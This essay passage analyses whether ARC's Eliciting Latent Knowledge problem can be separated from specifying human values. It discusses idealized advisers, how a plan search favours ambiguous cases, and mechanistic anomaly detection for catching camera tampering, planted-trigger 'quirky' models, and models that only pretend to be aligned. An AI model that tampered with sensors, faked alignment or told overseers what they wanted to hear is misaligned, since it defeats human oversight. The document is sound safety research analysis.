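Christiano answered that, if everything works, the method filters out anything in the environment that significantly changes a person's values, unless the person specifically wants it. Food gets through because people want food in particular, rather than any arrangement of atoms they could swallow. People can also have preferences about which arguments they hear. But if they can't decide, or even define, whether a friend is helping or manipulating them, he said the method gives the AI no incentive to help them work it out.

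He mentioned that people could cope by separating and reflecting on their own until they are wise enough to judge who is safe to talk to. Or they could deal only with people they trust, or commit early to doing without powerful AI advisers, although he thought time for such commitments was fast running out. Dai replied that he had thought the proposal was more ambitious, and suggested stating explicitly that it isn't designed to block manipulation while letting helpful arguments through.

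A drawback of this filter is that it discounts changes that a person doesn't know to want. Suppose the owner has never thought about chimpanzees, and one evening a neighbour gives him an argument that would, over five years, convince him that keeping them in cages is wrong. On 999 other possible evenings, the neighbour talks about the weather. The filter gives the owner's new opinion the same tiny weight as the paperclip maker's. He could avoid this by deciding in advance that he wants to hear the best arguments about animals, because the evenings would then no longer look equally good to him. But he can do that only for subjects that he already suspects are important.

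Time would make up for some of this. If he has a 20% chance each year of encountering the argument, about 89% of his possible selves will have encountered it after ten years (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and the average will reflect it. A message that works only in one exact form, like the marketer's, is less likely to reach most of them. But this also favours catchy falsehoods, because it favours any argument that spreads easily.

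Averaging therefore avoids the question of what counts as manipulation, but it relies on a different standard of good deliberation, that changes of mind a person didn't ask for are suspect. People disagree about that standard. For example, someone who found her vocation in a book a stranger left on a train may be glad that nobody averaged away the book's influence on her.

### Ideal advisers

The circularity objection would fail if people could describe good conditions in purely factual terms, because they could then create those conditions without judging which influences are good. Roderick Firth attempted such a description in 1952, when he proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. His observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them vividly, has no personal stake or passions, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being.

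In 1986 Peter Railton proposed that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of him would want him to want in his actual situation. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him.

The theory is attractive because the adviser knows a plain fact about milk that Lonnie doesn't. It runs into difficulties when the adviser has to compare whole lives. David Sobel argued in 1994 that doing this well requires knowing what each life is like from the inside. But some lives depend on not knowing the alternatives, and having one experience changes how the next one feels, so the verdict may depend on the order in which the adviser experiences the lives. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that what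 a person can appreciate depends on her character and abilities. An adviser who could appreciate every life would need traits that she lacks, and it is unclear why she should treat this stranger's preferences as an authority on her own good. In the thread about ARC's report, Ramana Kumar raised the related problem that what people believe can depend on how they came to believe it, even if everything else is the same. He thought ARC was right to put this problem off for as long as possible and work on cases where it matters little.

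In 2005 David Enoch asked the more basic question of why anyone should idealize at all. If you want to know the time, you have a good reason to prefer a judge with sharp eyes and a working clock, since he is more likely to be right about something that doesn't depend on him. A philosopher who thinks that the adviser's reactions make things good can't give this reason, because there is no prior fact for the adviser to be right about. Sobel replied that a person who misunderstands an option isn't really reacting to that option, so information matters even without an independent truth. Enoch wasn't satisfied, and he began his answer, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, by observing that philosophers who build normative facts out of our responses rarely count all of our actual responses.

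The philosopher Dale Dorsey has argued that both sides overlooked how different the roles of idealization can be in such theories. Deliberation also has more than one role in the plan for delegates, who discover some answers and decide others. Conditions are good for discovery if they lead to true answers, and people can test conditions on questions they have already settled. Someone who does arithmetic after a week without sleep will make mistakes, whatever anyone values. But if the question about the moon calls for a decision, there is no record of right answers to use in comparing the owner who went on the retreat with the owner who stayed at home. Enoch's question and the circularity objection both apply to such decisions.

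In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has worked on risks from AI, examined whether anything determines the right way to idealize a person. One candidate is to give the person all the facts. Carlsmith pointed out that a being who knew all the facts would be so unlike him, perhaps with a brain the size of a galaxy, that he might not recognise its values. He imagined such a version of himself recommending a world of intricate mirrors and light over a world of happy puppies, for reasons it could not explain to him. Knowing all the facts also doesn't determine how to resolve a conflict between two things he cares about for their own sake, and people who learn the same things in a different order may end up with different values.

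Another possible standard for good reflection is the person's own present view of how he should reflect. But he may be torn about that too, or wrong about it. Appealing instead to the view he would hold after ideal reflection is circular, because one must first say which reflection is ideal. It isn't enough that he endorses the process afterwards, because a thoroughly brainwashed person may well endorse the brainwashing.

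Carlsmith also described a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic and regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would convert him has to decide whether reading it is part of ideal reflection. He might call it brainwashing beforehand, but afterwards he would say that it opened his eyes. One possible test is whether the same technique could have persuaded him of anything. This seems to rule out hypnosis, but it also rules out people's love for their home towns, since they would have loved another town if they had grown up there. It doesn't rule out the novel, which persuades through its content. Carlsmith concluded that no hypothetical version of a person can tell him what to value unless he chooses to let it.

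### A rough standard may be enough

This conclusion is less damaging to the delegation plan than it sounds. Carlsmith was criticizing the idea that ideal reflection makes things valuable, which requires a single, fully specified process. He explicitly set aside the search for a process that one would be happy to trust over one's present judgement. The owner needs only a process of that kind, and he already has reason to trust a later self who has eaten, slept, read widely and talked to people who disagree with him.

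People already use rough standards to protect deliberation. A court may set aside a will if a carer pressured a dying man into changing it, and a surgeon should not take consent from a patient who is too drunk to understand the risks. Judges and doctors settle most cases without much dispute, even though they have no complete definition of undue influence or consent.

Their cases mostly come from ordinary life, though, while an AI's plans come from a search, which worried Charlie Steiner in the thread about ARC's report. Christiano suggested testing such worries on a concrete case in which people might judge differently and it would be catastrophic for the AI not to make the "correct" judgement. Steiner thought there are cases in which people would make catastrophic judgements.

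Christiano's test is fair, and many border cases pass it. It hardly matters whether we trust the owner who came back from the retreat if his verdict concerns only his own garden. But if his verdict decides what happens to a moon, the choice between his possible selves could matter a great deal, and then the rough standard is too rough. An AI could make such cases less common by keeping doubtful influences away from the delegates whose verdicts carry the most weight, but that is the kind of filter Dai asked about.

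Defenders of the plan can also argue that a procedure is easier to agree on than an outcome. Two people who disagree about a defendant's guilt can agree that nobody should bribe the jury, and people with opposite views about the moon can agree that nobody should drug the delegates. This works as long as neither side can foresee whom the procedure will favour.

In education, people can often predict how the conditions of deliberation will affect the outcome. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The parents thought high school would draw the children away from their faith. Justice William Douglas, who dissented in part, objected that only one of the three children had testified about what she wanted. The dispute was largely about which influences would form the children well and which would spoil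 them. People who argue about conditions of deliberation in cases like this are also arguing about outcomes, because they know roughly what kind of adult each upbringing produces.

### What has to be settled in advance

Before the first handover, somebody would have to decide at least the following:

- *Which influences are clearly unacceptable.* Threats, drugging and deception would be on nearly everyone's list.
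- *What to do about doubtful influences.* The AI could keep them out, let them in, or let them reach some delegates and not others.
- *How to weigh versions of a person who disagree.* Averaging is one rule, and it needs a decision about which versions to include.
- *How later delegates can change these decisions.*

These items leave open whether the growth on the moon matters, whether chimpanzees belong in cages and what makes a life go well. The list is far shorter than a specification of human values, and its least controversial item probably provides most of the protection. But the sufficiency claim is still too strong, because determinate answers from ELK would be enough only in combination with a rough standard of good deliberation, and that standard contains judgements about values.

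How to treat doubtful influences is the hardest question to settle neutrally. A strict filter protects people from marketers but also tends to preserve whatever they value now, including their mistakes. Loosening it lets them learn from strangers but exposes them to marketers. People who think present values are mostly sound will prefer a stricter filter than people who think we are probably doing something terrible without noticing.

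Letting delegates revise the filter helps only if they can see its faults. A filter that kept out every criticism of itself would produce delegates who approved of it, so the approval of people whom a standard has shaped is weak evidence that the standard is good. Agreement between groups that reflected separately under different standards, somewhat as Christiano suggested, would be better evidence. If the owner who went on the retreat and the owner who stayed at home agree about the moon, nobody needs to decide which of them to trust. If they still disagree after comparing everything they know, more facts about the moon won't help, and somebody has to choose between them.

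## What breaks if the two problems cannot be separated

The choice between the owner who went on the retreat and the owner who stayed at home can wait until long after the reporter is finished. If people also face choices like this while building and testing the reporter, ELK depends on values in more places than its designers intended. What the designers lose depends on which of the four separation claims fails.

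### What each failure costs

If the definition claim fails, people still have to label questions that have no value-free answer. For example, if the AI keeps the guard awake until dawn, seven of ten labellers might say that she came to no harm. If the developers go by the majority, the reporter learns to tell the owner that nobody came to harm, in the same way it tells him that the door is shut. Without meaning to, the seven labellers have decided that losing a night's sleep doesn't count as harm. Labellers who worked nights themselves might have decided the opposite. The owner can't object, because he doesn't know that anyone made a judgement.

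ARC's forgiving training rule doesn't solve this, because it only moves the decision from the labellers to accidents of training. It would be better to record that the labellers split seven to three and show the split to whoever is responsible for the guard. This takes little effort, but the team has to stop treating labelling as clerical work.

If the data claim fails, a reporter can be honest and still mislead. The clear labels did not settle whether "the same diamond" means the same matter or a stone that has stayed in place without a break. Suppose the reporter learned the second meaning, and the AI swaps every atom of the stone. The owner asks whether this is the diamond he left there, and the reporter answers "yes". Friedl and colleagues would count this as honest, because the system's own model makes it the most probable answer. The reporter also has the facts about the atoms right.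 But the owner keeps the stone because his grandmother wore it, and he now falsely believes that some of what she wore is still there.

An estate agent who grew up beside a railway can mislead a buyer in the same way by sincerely calling a flat quiet. A probe for lies would find none, and an auditor who tested the reporter on ordinary nights would find nothing wrong. The owner could find out by asking whether any of the atoms are new, but he would first have to suspect that he needed to ask.

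The claim that ELK can be solved before human values are specified fails if nobody can say what a finished solution looks like without saying what matters. Christiano and colleagues imagine work on ELK ending in a debate about what a model "really knows", and they would count reaching that debate as significant progress. It would be progress, but once a team had run out of failures that everyone recognises, it could be working towards an undefined target.

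There is also a practical risk that nobody starts on the half of the problem that researchers postponed. Mike Winer's 2026 post for ARC, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, lists what ARC's plan for aligning a powerful AI requires. One item is "something to align to", a mathematically well-defined function that scores a model's outputs, or states of the world, by how good they are. He considers this the most neglected part of the agenda and writes that ARC has spent very little time on it recently. Few people have both the strong grasp of ARC's methods and the decent knowledge of the rest of the field needed to work on it productively.

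Winer speaks only for himself, and he doesn't conclude that the order was wrong. The target he finds most plausible is close to the plan for delegates. He suspects that if ARC's tools work at all, they could be used to train a model towards this target or towards a prediction of some idealized future self. This is the original order claim, but more than four years after ARC posed the problem, the work that was supposed to come later has barely begun.

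The safety argument for narrow elicitation depends on the sufficiency claim, which fails if some of the questions that matter are unclear even in a future that is going well. Narrow elicitation would still be very useful, because it would expose a rigged camera or a kidnapped guard. But a plan could pass every clear question and still be rejected by people if they had settled the unclear ones.

A defender might answer that unclear cases are rare. That would be reassuring if the AI picked its plans at random.

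### How a search finds the rare cases

Suppose, with invented figures, that the vault's AI compares 10,000 plans. Of these, 9,900 are clear cases, from which the reporter has already removed the bad plans. The other 100 are border cases, such as plans that replace some of the diamond's atoms, and the reporter accepts them all. The AI scores each plan and carries out the one with the highest score. The clear plans' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The border cases' scores have mean 2 and the same standard deviation.

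The best clear plan scores about 3.85 on average, and the best border case scores about 4.5. The AI therefore chooses a border case about nine times in ten, although only one plan in a hundred is a border case. In a smaller search, with 99 clear plans and one border case, the AI would choose the border case only about a third of the time.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that border cases score better on average. If their mean were 1, the AI would choose a border case about a quarter of the time, and if it were 0, only 1% of the time. A higher mean is plausible when the unclear word blocked something profitable. For example, a plan that sells the original atoms makes money that a plan leaving the stone alone cannot. But many border cases are merely odd, and odd plans can cost more to carry out.

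The example also assumes that the scores are independent, that they are normally distributed even far from the mean, and that a plan's score does not reflect whatever makes the case unclear. Choosing a border case does not necessarily lead to a terrible outcome, since the owner might approve of many of these plans after thinking about them. The figures only estimate how often the AI would act on an unsettled question.

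### Rejecting unclear plans

The simplest response is for the reporter to answer "unclear" and for the AI to drop the plan. In the illustration, this lowers the chosen plan's score by about two thirds of a standard deviation. That may be a small loss for one vault, but Christiano and colleagues want people who take a cautious path to remain competitive, and a rival AI that accepts unclear plans would have that advantage every evening.

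The reporter also has to recognise the unclear plans. Suppose it recognises some share of the 100 borderline cases, and the ones it misses score no differently from the rest.

| Share recognised | Border cases left | Chance that the AI chooses one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | about 90% |
| 90% | 10 | about 31% |
| 99% | 1 | about 4% |

So a filter that catches nine out of ten border cases still lets the AI act on a border case in almost a third of its choices. That share would be higher if the cases that slipped through also had unusually high scores.

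Rejecting a plan can also amount to an answer, as switching off a ventilator did. Suppose the battery in the guard's implant is running down, and it is unclear whether the implant counts as treatment or interference. Replacing the battery is an unclear plan, but so is letting it run down, and a rule that rejects every unclear plan leaves the AI no permitted option. If the rule makes an exception for doing nothing, it favours the status quo.

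### Asking people

The AI could instead ask the owner about border cases. He wouldn't have to judge them all, because the AI only needs to ask about those that score higher than the best clear plan. In the illustration, there are about four of these on an average evening. The owner would also know he was making a value judgement, unlike the labellers who decided about the guard's sleep.

However, a search picked the four cases out of 10,000, so they are likely to be harder to judge than borderline cases he would meet in ordinary life. He also depends on a short description of each plan, and the choice of facts in it may determine his answer. A second AI could argue against the plan, which would help if that AI had access to everything the first one knew.

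The owner would also make about 1,460 rulings a year at four an evening, some of them late at night and some inconsistent with others. The AI would have to decide which earlier rulings a new case resembles. By then he would have begun to specify his values after all, one case at a time.

There is no time to ask about some decisions. ARC's 2022 post *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* discusses what people can do after a system flags a suspicious case. They can shut the AI down and retrain it, but in some high-stakes situations even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe. In others, people could not adequately judge the case even after the system had flagged it.

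### Learning values and concepts together

If what a concept applies to depends on what its users care about, an AI could learn both at once. More labels of ordinary nights would never change the odds between "same matter" and "unbroken stay", but evidence about the owner can. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the AI assigns a 50% chance to the owner keeping the stone for its history and a 50% chance to his keeping it to cut glass. A dealer offers him an equally good diamond plus $500 in exchange, and he refuses. An owner who cared about the history would refuse 80% of the time, and a glass cutter 10%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that he cares about the history rises from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%.

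Suppose also that people who care about a stone's history mean "same matter" 90% of the time, and glass cutters do 20% of the time. The chance that the owner means "same matter" then rises from 55% to about 82%, without anyone asking him about atoms. This fits Demski's view that the right way to carry someone's concepts into a new model depends on that person's preferences.

If the two problems cannot be separated, ELK takes on the difficulties of inferring values. The owner may have refused because he thought the dealer was a crook, and an AI that misreads his motive will misinform him about his own vault. The reporter also becomes harder to check. Anyone can check a plain factual label by looking in the vault, but if the meaning of a question depends on who asks it, two owners can get opposite answers about the same stone, and an auditor has to know both of them well to say whether either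 answer is wrong. A reporter that takes account of what the owner cares about may also learn to tell him what he would like to hear.

A developer could limit the damage by letting the inferred values affect only the cases that clear labels don't settle. The reporter's answers about fake stones and rigged cameras would then not depend on anyone's wishes. But somebody would still have to decide which cases the labels settle.

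### Looking for unusual reasons

A more radical response is to stop translating the AI's knowledge into human concepts. The owner could ask only whether the video looks normal for the usual reason, not whether the diamond is still there. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection.

It grew out of an observation in the ELK report that the direct translator and the human simulator would both give consistent answers, but for different reasons. The translator's answers would be consistent because the predictor's internal state is, while the simulator's would be consistent because it searches for a story that would explain the video. Christiano and colleagues were more excited about studying such reasons than about any other approach, though they said they couldn't yet define a reason. Over the following year, ARC moved almost all its work on ELK to this approach.

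The method starts from a set of nights on which the diamond was in place and the video showed it there. Such a video is a very specific pattern, because millions of pixels must have the right values, views from different cameras must match, and the diamond must keep its position and shape. Researchers look for an explanation, called *π*, of why the predictor forecasts this pattern on those nights. The explanation must be mechanistic, meaning it refers only to the network's weights and inputs, so "the developers trained it to be accurate" does not count. On a new night, the system checks whether *π* still accounts for the forecast.

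In ARC's example, *π* is the explanation that the picture stays the same because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of the video, the picture doesn't change, but only because the thief made the fake match. If he tampers with the cameras, they no longer record that light. In both cases, *π* fails to explain the picture.

A network may have many reasons for forecasting a safe-looking diamond, and the training nights may include some unnoticed tampering. ARC therefore proposes a cautious rule. People choose a small *ε* that is larger than the share of training cases they think could involve tampering. A set of reasons is "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − *ε* of the training cases. The system clears a new case only if every plausibly good set explains it. The table gives an example with invented shares and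 *ε* at 0.2%.

| Why the diamond looks safe | Share of training cases | Can a plausibly good set leave it out? | On a new night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tried to steal it | 97% | No | Cleared |
| The door stopped a thief | 2.9% | No | Cleared |
| Someone rigged the camera | 0.1% | Yes | Flagged |
| The AI used a new kind of defence | 0% | Yes | Flagged |

The problem in the last row is serious, as ARC acknowledged. An AI that invents a clever defence looks as suspicious as one that tampers with the cameras. ARC gave several reasons for continuing anyway. An AI could still do a lot that people can't understand, as long as the diamond appears on camera by the usual mechanism. For some uses, such as catching a model that behaves well only during testing, it may be enough to flag unfamiliar cases and have people review them.

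ARC put more weight on using several sensors. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate in view of a camera. If nobody comes, or if the AI fights off a thief, both sensors give normal readings because the diamond is safe. If a thief rigs the camera and the plate separately, the readings don't share that cause. A system that looks for the nearest common cause of the two readings could therefore accept the new defence and still flag the tampering. Whether this works depends on the details of how explanations work, and ARC set the idea aside until it knew more about them.

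### Does "unusual" have an answer?

The method can handle the repaired diamond. ARC considers a thief who leaves a replica that matches the original down to the position of every atom, and concludes that even this would be unusual. A diamond normally keeps its shape because small disturbances are too weak to move its atoms. The theft was an enormous disturbance, and the shape survived only because someone arranged for it to. A repair that replaces 40% of the atoms is unusual in the same way, and nobody has to decide whether the result is the same diamond. ARC even finds it plausible to define "not stealing the diamond" as any action that leaves it on camera for the normal reason.

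But someone has to decide which differences make a reason unusual, because no two nights are exactly alike. Suppose a thief attacks the door with a kind of drill that does not appear in the training data, and the door holds. One could say that the door stopped him, as usual, or that the hinges survived a new pattern of vibration. Every night is unusual if the description is fine enough, but a glass copy is normal if the description is as coarse as "something on the pedestal reflected light into the camera".

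A researcher who has since left ARC expected events as mundane as the drill to cause false alarms, while others there thought only more outlandish events would. The researcher added that calling this a disagreement may not be meaningful, since nobody has an algorithm whose behaviour they could disagree about.

If ARC had a formal definition of explanation, this vagueness could disappear, because the predictor, the training nights and *ε* would determine whether a case is unusual. But the boundary might not fall where the owner wants it. It might group an implant that steadies the guard's hands with tiny computers that control her neurons. It might also treat a harm as normal because it was common in the training data. If the guards were exhausted on every training night, exhaustion would be a usual reason for a guard to look the way she does, so her case would not count as unusual. Whoever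 chooses the training nights therefore decides what counts as normal, just as the seven labellers decided what counted as harm.

The former ARC researcher also described a different test that people there had discussed, which doesn't depend on what is usual. The predictor forecasts what would happen if the AI carried out only half of its plan, because half-finished tampering tends to fail. If the AI plans to rig two cameras but rigs only one, they will show different things. Half of an honest defence may lose the diamond, but both cameras will show the loss. The test is known to go wrong when the thief is also trying to rig the cameras and the AI is protecting them. Half of that protection leaves one camera rigged, so the honest AI looks as if it tampered.

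Half of the repair, by contrast, leaves a stone with fewer new atoms, and both cameras show the same stone. This test would clear the repaired diamond, while the test for normal reasons would flag it. Both are sensible ways to look for trickery, but they give different results in a case that the facts don't settle. So mechanistic anomaly detection doesn't require defining "the same diamond", but some of the indeterminacy returns when we choose what to treat as suspicious.

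Experiments have so far dealt with clearer differences. ARC suggested, for example, studying a language model that writes a story in which a character gets a fact wrong, either because the model doesn't know the fact or because it expects the character to lie. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) used models with planted quirks, such as making errors when the name "Bob" appears. They trained detectors on the models' internal features to flag cases that differed substantially from the training cases. The detectors did very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks, and the method is not ready for high-stakes use. The detectors could also be checked against the planted quirks, whereas a border case would have no known correct answer.

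### ARC's work in 2025 and 2026

ARC has since moved from ELK to a more basic problem. In November 2025, ARC's *Competing with sampling* announced a new focus on understanding a neural network's outputs better than one can by running it on random inputs. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a visitor's account from December 2025, also describes the shift.

Random tests are poor at finding rare failures. If a model fails on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests have about a 99% chance of finding no failure. ARC wants to estimate the failure rate by analysing the network's weights, without assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for any type of network, some method of this kind does at least as well as random tests, on average over networks with random weights. Winer describes an algorithm for a simple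 type of network that does better than random tests in this setting. The recent posts listed on ARC's website are mainly about such estimates, and one launches a public contest to improve the algorithms.

In Winer's account, mechanistic anomaly detection is now an optional part of the plan. He thinks it would solve two serious problems if it worked: models that only pretend to be aligned, and models that get high scores in ways their developers didn't intend. But he writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he can't begin to say how it would work. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic, but ARC has mostly set it aside while it studies why models do well in training.

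Christiano gives a similar picture in *Returning to ARC* (2026), which announced his return as executive director. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete at about 10%. The plan assumes that every surprising result of a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely, and that finding such explanations for neural networks is feasible, which he thinks is less likely than not. He still believes that explanations would help developers define a training objective by the causes of what they observe, which is the idea behind anomaly detection. ARC hasn't spent much time on this lately because he expects the bottleneck to be finding explanations at all.

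That order of work is reasonable, since nobody can check whether a case has the usual explanation without first having an explanation. It also means that there has been little progress since 2022 on what should count as unusual.

The newer plan also requires a judgement about values. Winer would use the estimates to work out how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, then train the model until that estimate is acceptably low. Suppose an estimator finds that a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a guard and a one-in-a-thousand chance of drugging the guards so that they are permanently happy. Even if both figures are exactly right, the model's chance of causing a catastrophe is about a thousand times higher if drugging the guards counts as a catastrophe, and a better estimator couldn't determine whether it does.
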